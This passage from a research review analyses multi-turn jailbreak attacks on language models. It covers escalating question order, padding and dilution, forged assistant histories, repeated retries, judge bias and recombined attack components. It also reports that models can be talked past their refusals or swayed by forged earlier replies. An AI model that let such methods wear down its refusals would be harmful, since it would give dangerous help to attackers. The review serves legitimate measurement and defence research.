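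Other evidence on refusals in jailbreak conversations is mixed. Inserting a refusal reduced later compliance in Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but deleting failed turns barely helped the attacker by itself in *Reject, Remember, Retry*. In *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming* (2024), when the attacker stated its aim at the start, attacks on Mixtral 8x7B rarely worked on the first turn but worked more often on the next few. The attacker could therefore often overcome an early refusal.

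The repeated condition is therefore a poor measure of what ten turns can do, and it probably makes FITD's advantage look larger than it would against a neutral conversation of the same length. But refusals in the history can't explain FITD's advantage over the direct request, which has no history. That advantage was 59 points on GPT-4o.

### The same number of turns in a different order

The ordering experiment used MRCJ (multi-round conversational jailbreaking), an attack that asks a series of preparatory questions before the final harmful request. Each question has a label for its level of malice. Li and colleagues compared three schedules with the same number of turns:

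- *Rising*: the questions go from the lowest level to the highest.
- *Low-level repeated*: the attacker reuses questions from the low levels throughout.
- *Random*: the questions cover the available levels, but in no steady order.

With 50 final requests, the success rates were as follows:

| Target model | Rising | Low-level repeated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
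| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The average success rates are 89% for the rising order, 77% for low-level repetition and 60% for the random order. The rising order had the highest rate on four of the seven models and tied for the highest on the other three. On Qwen2, all three schedules succeeded on at least 47 of the 50 requests, which leaves little room to detect a difference.

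The rising order was clearly better than both alternatives only on Llama 3, where it succeeded on 41 requests, compared with 23 for low-level repetition and 24 for the random order. The rising and random orders differed by seven requests on ChatGLM and three on Gemma 2, and differences that small could easily be chance.

On the two Vicuna models, by contrast, mild questions worked just as well as increasingly sensitive ones, so the attack didn't need to escalate before the final request. But the random order still ruined it. Perhaps a sensitive question that comes too early provokes a refusal, which then stays in the history. If so, the rising order helps on these models because it avoids an early refusal, not because it builds up to the goal.

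Even on Llama 3, much of the effect came without escalation. Li and colleagues report that low-level repetition increased the success rate by 46 points, while the rising order increased it by 82. The mild questions may have helped through their content or their number, or the extra turns may just have given the attack more chances, since any successful reply within the budget counts.

The schedules also differ in content. Low-level repetition leaves out the more sensitive questions, so a lower score may mean the attack was missing useful material. The random order covers the same levels as the rising one, but the researchers drew the questions at random, so the text may differ. The rising order also always puts the most sensitive question just before the final request. If recent text influences models most, that position could matter more than the order of everything before it.

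A stricter test would shuffle the same questions. Suppose a tester asks a bookshop chatbot five questions about a detective novel, each of which makes sense alone, and then asks for the ending. The tester could shuffle the first four questions and keep the fifth in place. If the chatbot gives away the ending just as often, the gradual build-up made no difference, though the fifth question may have.

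Li and colleagues also varied how evenly malice rose, using seven profiles with the same number of steps and the same final level. Average success ranged from 71% to 90% across the profiles, and on one model it ranged from 10% to 100%.

Some of this variation is probably noise. One of the profiles closely resembles the rising order in the table, but it succeeded 14 points less often on Llama 3 and 22 points more often on ChatGLM. Smaller gaps between schedules are therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs. The models are also old, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The experiment is reasonable evidence that order can matter, at least on some models of that period, but it provides little evidence of how much order matters now.

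### Does length alone weaken refusals?

Models do become less safe in long conversations with a hostile user. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had refused at first. Nearly all replies were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were safe at a depth of 11 turns. This drop is much larger than the one repeated requests produced, so the simulated user was evidently doing more than rewording a question.

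A safety filter rated the user's messages as increasingly safe while the model's replies kept getting worse, which suggests that something earlier in the conversation was affecting the replies. But a user can pursue a harmful aim indirectly through messages that look safe, so the researchers say the pattern doesn't show that accumulated context is the only cause.

To test length separately, researchers can surround a request with text that has nothing to do with it. The cleanest such test comes from Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They hid 100 harmful requests at random points in text from old books and ended every prompt with the same neutral instruction. In some versions, the prompt stated the request in full. In others, the model had to work it out from separate pieces. A reply counted as safe unless the judge gave it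 the highest harmfulness score. The table shows the share of safe replies:

| | No padding | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request stated in full, 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| The same, Gemini 3 Flash only | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| The same, the other 14 models | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Request in pieces, 15 models | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Length weakens safety when the content stays the same, but usually not by much. One model accounts for more than half of the average fall for fully stated requests. Among the other 14, the largest fall at 64,000 tokens was nine points, and several models showed none.

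Length had a larger effect when the model had to infer the request, which is closer to a multi-turn jailbreak that never states its aim in full. Even then, the share of safe replies fell by only 13 points, and increasing the padding from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens made almost no further difference. Whether the request was stated in full had a much larger effect, a difference of 45 points before any padding was added.

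These figures may understate the effect, because a model that overlooks a buried request also gives a safe reply. Fu and colleagues ran a harmless version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, in which the model had to find a single instruction in the text. It succeeded 95% of the time without padding and 75% of the time with 64,000 tokens of padding.

However, most multi-turn jailbreaks are much shorter than this. The MHJ and ActorAttack conversations averaged about 2,700 and 5,300 tokens. The 16,000-token prompts that stated the request in full were three to six times as long, yet they had little effect on most models. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the shorter conversations work.

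### When the padding itself matters

Harmless text can have a much larger effect if it is about the same subject as the request. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, added such text to 80 harmful requests. The success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. On Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose only from 23% to 29%, and on a Mistral model it fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%.

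The researchers attribute the loss of safety to context length itself. But irrelevant text had much less effect on Llama 3.1 8B at the same lengths, so the subject of the text must have mattered too. The effect was also weaker when the harmful request came at the end of the prompt, where the latest message in a conversation normally is. For multi-turn jailbreaks, the result is better evidence that related content matters than that length does.

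Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They studied many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with example questions and answers, and tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. In their experiments, length mattered more than content. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and sometimes better, and even meaningless text could be effective.

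However, most of these prompts also included an instruction designed to make the model misbehave. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its maximum length. With the malicious instruction, success peaked early, at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompt grew longer, and recovered near the maximum. Prompt length clearly affected these models, but not in the simple way that the accumulation hypothesis suggests. The models were also older, and nearly all were open.

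Very long contexts can also make models refuse more. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens to multi-step tasks for AI agents. When the added text was random, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell sharply from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. Its abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while its results section describes a fall by half.

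Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate didn't make it more dangerous in this test. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks also dropped by half, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the additional refusals had nothing to do with safety. At such lengths, a change in refusals may mean only that the model is no longer following the task.

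Padding also makes harmful text a smaller share of the input, and this dilution can matter more than the added length. *LongGuard* (2026) separates the two effects in safety filters, the models that developers use to check text for harmful content. As harmless filler extended the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the filters' detection rate for unsafe text fell from 76% to 25%. When the researchers lengthened the input by repeating the unsafe text instead, the rate fell only from 85% to 67.5%, so most of the loss with filler came from dilution.

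If dilution affects chat models in the same way, harmless turns could help an attacker, whatever their order, by making the sensitive ones a smaller part of the conversation. But dilution can't explain why related text was so much more effective than irrelevant text in Shah and colleagues' experiment, since either would take up the same share of a prompt of a given length.

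## Does it matter whether the model wrote its own earlier replies?

A target model's earlier replies could help a jailbreak in several ways. They may supply *information*, as the three Ligurian menus do when the user asks for a shopping list for the second. They may set a *precedent* that the model follows. For example, a bookshop chatbot that has given away the endings of two novels may give away a third, even though the first two endings contain no information about the third book. The model may also *recognise* the replies as its own and give them more weight for that reason.

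These explanations lead to different predictions. If only information matters, the attack will work just as well when the user pastes the same facts into a message. If precedent matters, the history has to contain replies that comply, but another model could have written them. If recognition matters, another model's replies will work less well than the target's own, even when they contain the same information and comply to the same degree, so the difference would have to come from the wording.

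### Removing replies from ordinary tasks

Li, Li and colleagues took finished conversations about ordinary tasks, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, covering five models and six kinds of task, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The small average combines larger effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks and fell by 0.133 on Python coding tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149, while the other four models' scores rose. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, neutralising the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Earlier replies often misled the models, but the models seem to have needed them in some conversations.

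Shorter histories don't explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, the short placeholder raised scores by 0.069, and filler with as many words as the original replies raised them by 0.068.

To account for chance, the researchers also replayed 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly, keeping the history unedited and generating a new final answer. The neutralised histories scored 0.358 higher than these replays, and the filler versions 0.367 higher, so the edit clearly made a difference. These gains are much larger than 0.027 because the sample contained only failures, which had plenty of room to improve.

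Li, Li and colleagues selected 237 failed conversations and neutralised one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the score. This overstates how often a single edit helps, because each conversation had about six edited versions and an improvement in any of them counted. On average, 31.5% of the edits in a conversation improved the score, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% made it worse. In a smaller set, where the conversations were also replayed without edits, 57 of 219 edits scored better than the replay, 127 scored the same and 35 scored worse. The distance between the edited reply and the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to the result.

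*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations between people and chatbots. The study replaced each earlier chatbot reply with a one-sentence summary, then had four models answer the next message. Their answers were often as good as those given with the full history, or better. Replacing the replies with a placeholder that contained no information modestly reduced quality.

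Most of these histories contained replies that other chatbots had written. When the researchers used the tested model's own replies instead, the model often did about as well with the placeholder as with the full history. Sometimes its own replies made later answers worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one statistical method, then asked to switch to another. The model carried over a setting from its earlier code that caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when the earlier code was left out of the context.

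These findings may not apply to refusals. Ordinary tasks are scored on correctness, so removing earlier replies can help by removing wrong guesses. A jailbreak's success depends on whether the model complies. Removing earlier refusals and warnings could help the attacker, but removing material that the final request builds on could make the attack fail.

The M2S study removed the model's replies from human-written attacks, and most of those attacks evidently didn't need information from the replies. When *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* replayed attacks, the model wrote new replies, so the attacks that succeeded again didn't depend on the exact wording of the original ones. But the history still consisted of the model's own answers, so these replays can't separate the effect of precedent from that of recognition.

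### Do models stick to what they have already said?

Models tend to stand by an answer they can see. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer, sometimes with advice from an imaginary second model. The researchers either left the first answer visible in the history or hid it behind "xx".

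Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When it received advice that contradicted its first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Three larger or more capable models also kept their first answers more often when they could see them.

The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This supports the precedent explanation, and suggests that a precedent influences the model more when the model treats it as its own. It isn't evidence that Gemma recognizes its own writing, because the prompt stated who had written the answer.

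In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answers with wrong ones. The model abandoned 74.5% of the inserted answers but only 8.8% of its genuine ones. This difference may not depend on who wrote the answers, because the model could have rejected the inserted ones simply for being obviously wrong.

Moral dilemmas avoid this problem because they have no answer that everyone accepts. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models rate 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then added an invented position to the prompt and presented it as an earlier answer from the model, the user or another AI. The position always differed from the model's most likely rating. Models were generally more influenced by positions presented as their own, so an invented earlier answer can sway a model even when it contradicts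 what the model would have said. However, the researchers described the earlier answer in the prompt instead of inserting it as an assistant message.

Jordan explains the effects of refusing a larger request in similar terms. Such a refusal made four of the nine models more likely to grant the smaller request and three less likely, with no clear effect on the other two. Jordan suggests that the models were staying consistent with the refusal, and that the result depended on how much the refusal had ruled out. For example, a model can consistently name one institution it dislikes after declining to rank every institution of that kind, but not after declining to judge such institutions at all.

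All the refusals in Jordan's main experiment were the models' own, so we can't tell whether forged ones would have had the same effect. If the consistency explanation is right, a broad refusal may make later compliance less likely, just as a record of compliance may make it more likely.

### Invented histories

An attacker can also invent the assistant's earlier replies. In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2024, a single prompt contains a long series of made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, followed by the attacker's real question. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) connects the attack to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word.

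Anil and colleagues found that success rose sharply with the number of exchanges in the prompt. The target model wrote none of the answers in those exchanges, and the answers address other questions, so they provide little of the information needed to answer the last one. The attack therefore seems to work by setting a precedent for the model to follow. It needs no live conversation, since all the exchanges can fit in one message.

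But precedent may not be the whole explanation. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones on the models they tested, which a record of harmful compliance can't explain. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) says the mechanism is still unexplained. As a defence, it proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour to the prompt, without retraining the model.

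The attack still works on unmodified models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested prompts with 0 to 256 examples, with three restarts for each harmful request, and found that replies became more harmful as the number of examples grew. The paper also found that a common type of judge, which only checks whether a reply contains harmful text, can count a success when a malfunctioning model merely repeats examples from the prompt. The paper instead used StrongREJECT, which scores whether the reply helps with the actual request.

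Experiments that edit or insert replies within multi-turn jailbreaks have had mixed results:

- In an ablation on 50 requests, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, found that edited replies raised the success rate on five of six models and slightly lowered it on the other.
- In *Response Attack* (2025), success against Gemini 2.5 fell from 83.5% to 52.5% without an inserted reply. But the researchers removed the user's follow-up message along with it, so either could have caused the drop.
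- Leaving out an invented dialogue made no evident difference to the success rate in *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025).

None of these tests isolates the effect of authorship. Editing a reply changes both its author and its content, and omitting it also removes the information it contained. An attack may do better after an edit because the new reply is more useful or less cautious. If so, the same reply would have helped just as much had the model written it.

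The invented dialogues of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues succeeded on nearly all requests by the looser standard. An attacker therefore doesn't need genuine replies from the model to reach a high success rate, at least against the four open models in that test.

The role structure may still matter, since attacks succeeded less often when the same dialogues were flattened into one user message. Labelling the forged answers as assistant messages may have made them more effective, but the comparison also favoured the multi-turn versions in other ways.

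Forged histories can also reach deployed chatbots. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites a study of 17 third-party chatbot plugins, together used by more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins sent the conversation history without checking whether it had been altered. By forging it, attackers could make prompt injection, which inserts their instructions into a model's input, three to eight times as successful. These figures concern prompt injection, not multi-turn jailbreaks, but an attacker who forges a history for a jailbreak exploits the same missing check.

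### Can models tell which replies are theirs?

Forged replies might work less well if models noticed them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games. They kept questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings, then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. The inserted text was either a complete earlier reply, the start of the current answer, or part of the model's reasoning.

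When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the text, it correctly disowned inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the version, and never disowned text it had written. But its answer often didn't match its behaviour. With inserted earlier replies, Opus returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still identifying the forged reply as its own. In another 4%, it disowned the reply but stayed with the forged choice.

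Whether a model identifies a forgery and whether it goes along with it seem to depend on different features of the text. An unfamiliar style made the Anthropic models more likely to identify a forgery, but had little consistent effect on whether they went along with it. That depended much more on whether the text clashed with their preferences. So a model that departs from a forged history may just be returning to its usual answer, without having noticed the forgery.

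In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took multi-turn conversations from two existing datasets and replaced one assistant message in each, usually with a reply from another model. They asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited the message. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models did worse than guessing.

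When the models weren't asked about tampering, they mentioned it in fewer than 1% of their continuations, and they carried on about as readily after a replaced message as after an original one. In a casual conversation about crime figures for a street in Richmond, Virginia, the researchers inserted a long, formal answer. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 85% when asked, but when only told to continue, it adopted the formal style of the inserted answer.

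This is good evidence that forged text can steer a conversation without the model commenting on it, even when the model could identify it. It is weaker evidence about whether models recognise their own writing, because the original messages came from the datasets and the tested models hadn't written those either. The models were judging whether one message fitted in with the others.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of recognition. Models rated the risk or correctness of an action, such as a code change. The same action appeared either in a user message or in an earlier assistant message. Models often rated it more favorably in the assistant message, and the difference was largest when the model had produced the action itself.

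In one test, GPT-5 wrote code to fix software problems and then rated it. When the code came from the user in a new conversation, GPT-5 rated working code above faulty code 99% of the time. When the code was in its own earlier turn, this fell to 92%, mainly because GPT-5 rated the faulty code higher. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same code and stayed at 99% even when the code appeared in an earlier assistant message. The bias here therefore depended on the rater having written the code, as well as on where the code appeared.

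Telling a model that it had written a piece of code had little effect when the code appeared in a user message. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whoever the prompt named as the author. But when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the earlier answer to another model, their results changed completely. A label may be able to remove a model's bias toward an earlier answer but not create that bias, though the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

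In a separate set of 200 fixed scenarios, such as scam emails, some ratings shifted when an action was presented as the rating model's own, even though that model had produced none of the actions. The shift therefore doesn't always depend on the model recognizing its own output. An attacker who forges assistant messages might benefit from this even if the model wouldn't have written them.

Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, not refusals. If their result carries over to harmful requests, a live attack such as Crescendo would have an advantage that a forged history can't fully copy, because the model wrote the earlier compliant replies itself. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to give a model the same harmful request in two conditions, once after its own reply and once after another model's reply that matches it in content and caution.

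## How much of the advantage comes from extra tries and feedback?

A five-turn attack often gets five chances to succeed, while a single-message attack that runs once gets one. In their survey, Li and colleagues count a multi-turn jailbreak as successful if the judge's score reaches a set threshold at any turn within the budget. Many automated attacks stop as soon as they reach that threshold. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), for example, the attacking model can revise its message and try again for up to ten turns.

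If each of k independent tries succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same as when testing several edited versions of an attack.

Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, describe an attack in which one language model disguises a harmful request and, after each failure, uses the target's reply to write a new version. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. The researchers suggest that long conversations erode a model's defences. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed

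1 − 0.65^5 ≈ 88%

of the time, with no help from the conversation.

That calculation assumes that all requests are equally difficult. Suppose instead that half of them have a 70% chance of success on each try and the other half never work. The average for one try is still 35%, but five tries succeed on only 0.5 × (1 − 0.3^5) ≈ 50% of requests. In the extreme case, 35% of requests always work, the rest never do, and extra tries add nothing. Depending on how much the requests differ, five independent tries could produce any result from 35% to 88%, so researchers can't tell from the gap between 35% and 86% whether the dialogue helped. To find out, they would have to send each opening message several times in new conversations.

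Extra tries are a natural explanation for AutoAdv's multi-turn advantage, because its first message already contains the whole request in disguise, so each turn is a complete attempt. Crescendo's early turns only lead up to the request.

In a revised version of the paper, also titled *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025), the attack succeeded 95% of the time within six turns, 24 points more than with one. The first message must therefore have succeeded about 71% of the time, and six independent tries at that rate would succeed 99.9% of the time. The later turns added less than half as much as in the earlier version because the first message was much stronger, like PsychJail's. Each further turn also added less than the one before, a pattern that retries alone produce. For example, if each try has a 35% chance of success, the first adds 35 points, the second 23 and the fifth 6.

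### Sending the same message again

Sending the same request many times can work almost as often as the best jailbreak methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 unaltered requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the randomness of the replies set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most scored below 60%.

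The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. So the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was, but it is a reason to be skeptical of jailbreaks that need 50 tries to do slightly better.

The result also shows how much the chance of success can differ between requests. About 27 of the 160 requests failed on all 50 tries. If every request had even a 10% chance of success on each try, we would expect fewer than one to fail all 50.

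In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each of 100 requests at many different settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the share of requests with at least one success kept rising as randomness increased. More randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that had almost none, and small chances add up over many tries. Two attacks with the same success rate on one try can therefore have very different success rates after 49 tries.

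### Five attacks with the same limits

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to compare multi-turn attacks under equal conditions. They ran five attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and used the same model to write the attacker's messages in each. Four of the attacks were Crescendo, FITD, X-Teaming and ActorAttack (under its later name, ActorBreaker). The fifth, Chain of Attack (CoA), prepares a series of messages meant to bring the replies steadily closer in meaning to the harmful request.

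Conversations could have up to five turns. With the large budget, an attack could exchange up to 50 messages and replies with the target, and it could retry and restart roughly as in its original paper. With the small budget, it had ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The table shows the success rates (%) with the large budget, then the small one, as scored by each attack's own judge:

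| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 → 79.3 | 24.1 → 24.8 | 72.3 → 73.0 | 61.0 → 57.9 |
| CoA | 92.5 → 80.5 | 81.1 → 45.9 | 97.5 → 84.3 | 83.7 → 62.9 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 → 30.8 | 35.2 → 15.1 | 59.8 → 23.9 | 52.2 → 25.2 |
| FITD | 86.8 → 79.3 | 71.1 → 65.4 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 93.1 → 88.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 → 71.7 | 56.6 → 31.8 | 89.9 → 69.2 | 76.6 → 45.3 |

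ActorBreaker's average success rate was 53% with the large budget, which let it start over with five different "actors", and 24% with the small one, which allowed only one. X-Teaming went from ten strategies to one and lost 23 points on average. Much of the success of these two attacks evidently came from starting new conversations. But if all requests were equally hard, five independent tries at 24% would succeed about 74% of the time, well above ActorBreaker's 53%, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

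Crescendo and FITD hardly changed, but restarts might still help them. According to the listed settings, Crescendo's large budget allowed ten retries per turn instead of three, but not the ten independent runs used in the original paper. FITD prepared three series of messages instead of one, then merged them into a single conversation.

### The judge changes the ranking too

Requiring three judges to agree, as Zhang and colleagues did when they rescored the results, changes the order of the attacks. These are the averages across the four models:

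| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Large budget, all three judges | Small budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| CoA | 88.7% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 34.0% | 16.7% |
| FITD | 85.9% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 62.3% | 45.8% |

CoA and FITD lead in the first column, but in the last column Crescendo rises from fourth to first, X-Teaming is second and FITD is fourth. FITD's success rate under CoA's judge was less than half its rate under its own judge, although both judges give yes-or-no verdicts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack may overcount that attack's successes. But requiring three judges to agree may be too strict, since one mistaken verdict can remove a real success.

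Crescendo's lead over X-Teaming is uncertain. Under the strictest conditions, it was ahead by 4 to 8 points on three models and behind by 7 on GPT-5. With 159 requests per attack, chance alone could produce differences of about ten points.

Even a judge with the same overall accuracy for two target models can make one look safer. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

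TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models each give in half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

False alarms matter more when an attack gets extra tries. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of five safe replies 23% of the time, and at least one of ten 40% of the time. An attack that stops at the first flagged reply will count these errors as successes.

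The scoring rule in the revised AutoAdv could count a refusal as a successful jailbreak. It adds up scores for compliance, convincingness and detail, and counts a total above half the maximum as a success. A refusal gets 0 for compliance, but if the judge gives it 4 out of 5 on each of the other two measures, its total is 8 out of 15, which is above half.

### How the attacker uses its tries

To see which parts of an attack matter, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other four attacks. They tested three kinds of parts: *prompt generation* writes the next message, *refinement* rewrites a message that has failed, and *flow control* determines whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. They targeted GPT-4o and allowed up to 20 exchanges and no restarts.

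Prompt generation mattered most. Crescendo's method was the best, and replacing it with another attack's lowered the success rate substantially. Changes to refinement and flow control had moderate effects. The researchers had to simplify some of the parts to fit them together. For example, ActorBreaker kept only one actor, and FITD lost one of its two ways of responding to a refusal.

They then combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The resulting attack, CrescendoX, beat both on 19 of 21 models. Crescendo did best on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all 21, CrescendoX averaged 71%, compared with 55% for Crescendo and 51% for X-Teaming.

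CrescendoX and Crescendo write new messages in the same way and have the same limits, so CrescendoX's 16-point gain comes from how it responds to results. Crescendo retries only when the judge gives the lowest score, whereas CrescendoX uses X-Teaming's flow control, which retries whenever the score fails to beat the best so far. CrescendoX therefore probably used more of the 20 exchanges it was allowed, and some of its gain may come from these extra tries.

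Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs a variety of plans. They ran Crescendo's prompt generation up to 15 times with the same general strategy, relying on random sampling to vary the conversations. They gave X-Teaming's prompt generation a new strategy for each run, and used the same refinement and flow control for both. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly and reached about the same level by the end.

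The prepared strategies added little variety. On GPT-4o, the opening messages of different runs had an average similarity of 0.81 for Crescendo and 0.77 for X-Teaming, where higher means more alike. Averaged over all turns, the figures were 0.82 and 0.81.

### New conversations, old refusals and lessons learned

A second try after a refusal can help or hurt for different reasons, depending on what remains in the target's context and what the attacker has learned. The table shows the four combinations, with an example of each:

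| | Attacker doesn't use the failed reply | Attacker learns from the failed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Target gets a new conversation | Repeated sampling by Chouldechova and colleagues | PAIR, as tested by He and colleagues |
| Failed try stays in the target's context | Repeated requests in Li and colleagues' survey | AutoAdv |

Only the top-left cell measures the effect of extra tries alone. Li and colleagues gained little by repeating requests, but the earlier refusals may have made later tries less likely to succeed. AutoAdv combines extra tries, earlier refusals and learning, so its results can't show how much each contributes.

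PAIR rewrites a single message after each failure. He et al. gave it five tries, each in a new conversation with the target, and compared it with attacks of up to five turns. Averaged over three open models and three benchmarks, PAIR succeeded on 20% of requests, Crescendo on 29% and X-Teaming on 38%. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, PAIR did at least as well as Crescendo on every benchmark. Another single-message attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, averaged 41%, more than any of the four multi-turn attacks that didn't use a specially trained attacker.

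The results on gpt-oss-20b are harder to explain by the number of tries. No single-message attack exceeded a 6% success rate on any benchmark, while ActorAttack reached between 27% and 41%. Its indirect questions may explain the difference better than the conversation does, since Crescendo, also a multi-turn attack, reached only 7% to 11%. The attacks also used different attacking models.

He and colleagues found that how much an early refusal hurts an attack depends on the target model. Their attack could recover from a refusal in the first two turns on Qwen2.5 7B, but rarely on gpt-oss-20b. On models like gpt-oss-20b, starting a new conversation may help the attacker more than continuing the old one with what they have learned.

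A more direct comparison of learning with fresh tries comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper mainly about detecting misuse. An attacking model had up to ten turns to get past a monitor and obtain a harmful answer, and it was told after each turn whether it had managed either. The researchers ran this 20 times for each of 100 requests. If M of the 20 first attempts on a request worked, they estimated the success rate of T independent first attempts as

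1 − (1 − M/20)^T

They calculated this separately for each request before averaging, so differences in difficulty did not inflate the result. For every number of tries above one, repeating the first attempt did better than learning from failures. This was still true after better instructions raised first-attempt success from 20% to 26%. Showing the attacker successful and failed attempts from other runs reversed the result, but by a negligible margin.

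If anything, the calculation favours the attacker that learns. A request with a 2% chance of success has about a two-in-three chance of failing all 20 first attempts, and the formula then puts its chance of success at zero.

In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, by contrast, letting the attacker remember its failed attempts added 12 points when those attempts had been deleted from the target's history. The results may be compatible. An attacker that forgets its failures can send nearly the same message again, whereas independent first attempts vary at random. Memory may help mainly by preventing repetition, which random variation could also do.

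### Planning ahead or reacting to replies

In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write all the messages of an attack before the target answered any of them. Only the last reply was judged, so a longer conversation gave the attack no extra chances to succeed. SEMA still succeeded on 80.1% of requests on average across three models, more than multi-turn attacks that reacted to the target's replies.

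SEMA's results show that a multi-turn attack can succeed without feedback during the conversation. They can't establish that planning is better than reacting, because SEMA's attacker was specially trained and the attacks it beat followed templates.

Training alone can greatly increase an attacker's success rate. The attacker that He and colleagues used, a small model with 3 billion parameters, succeeded on 29% of requests before training and 85% afterwards, with the same five-turn limit. Its training settings imply more than 4,000 practice conversations. A budget that counts only queries during the test leaves out the many tries a trained attacker has already made and learned from.

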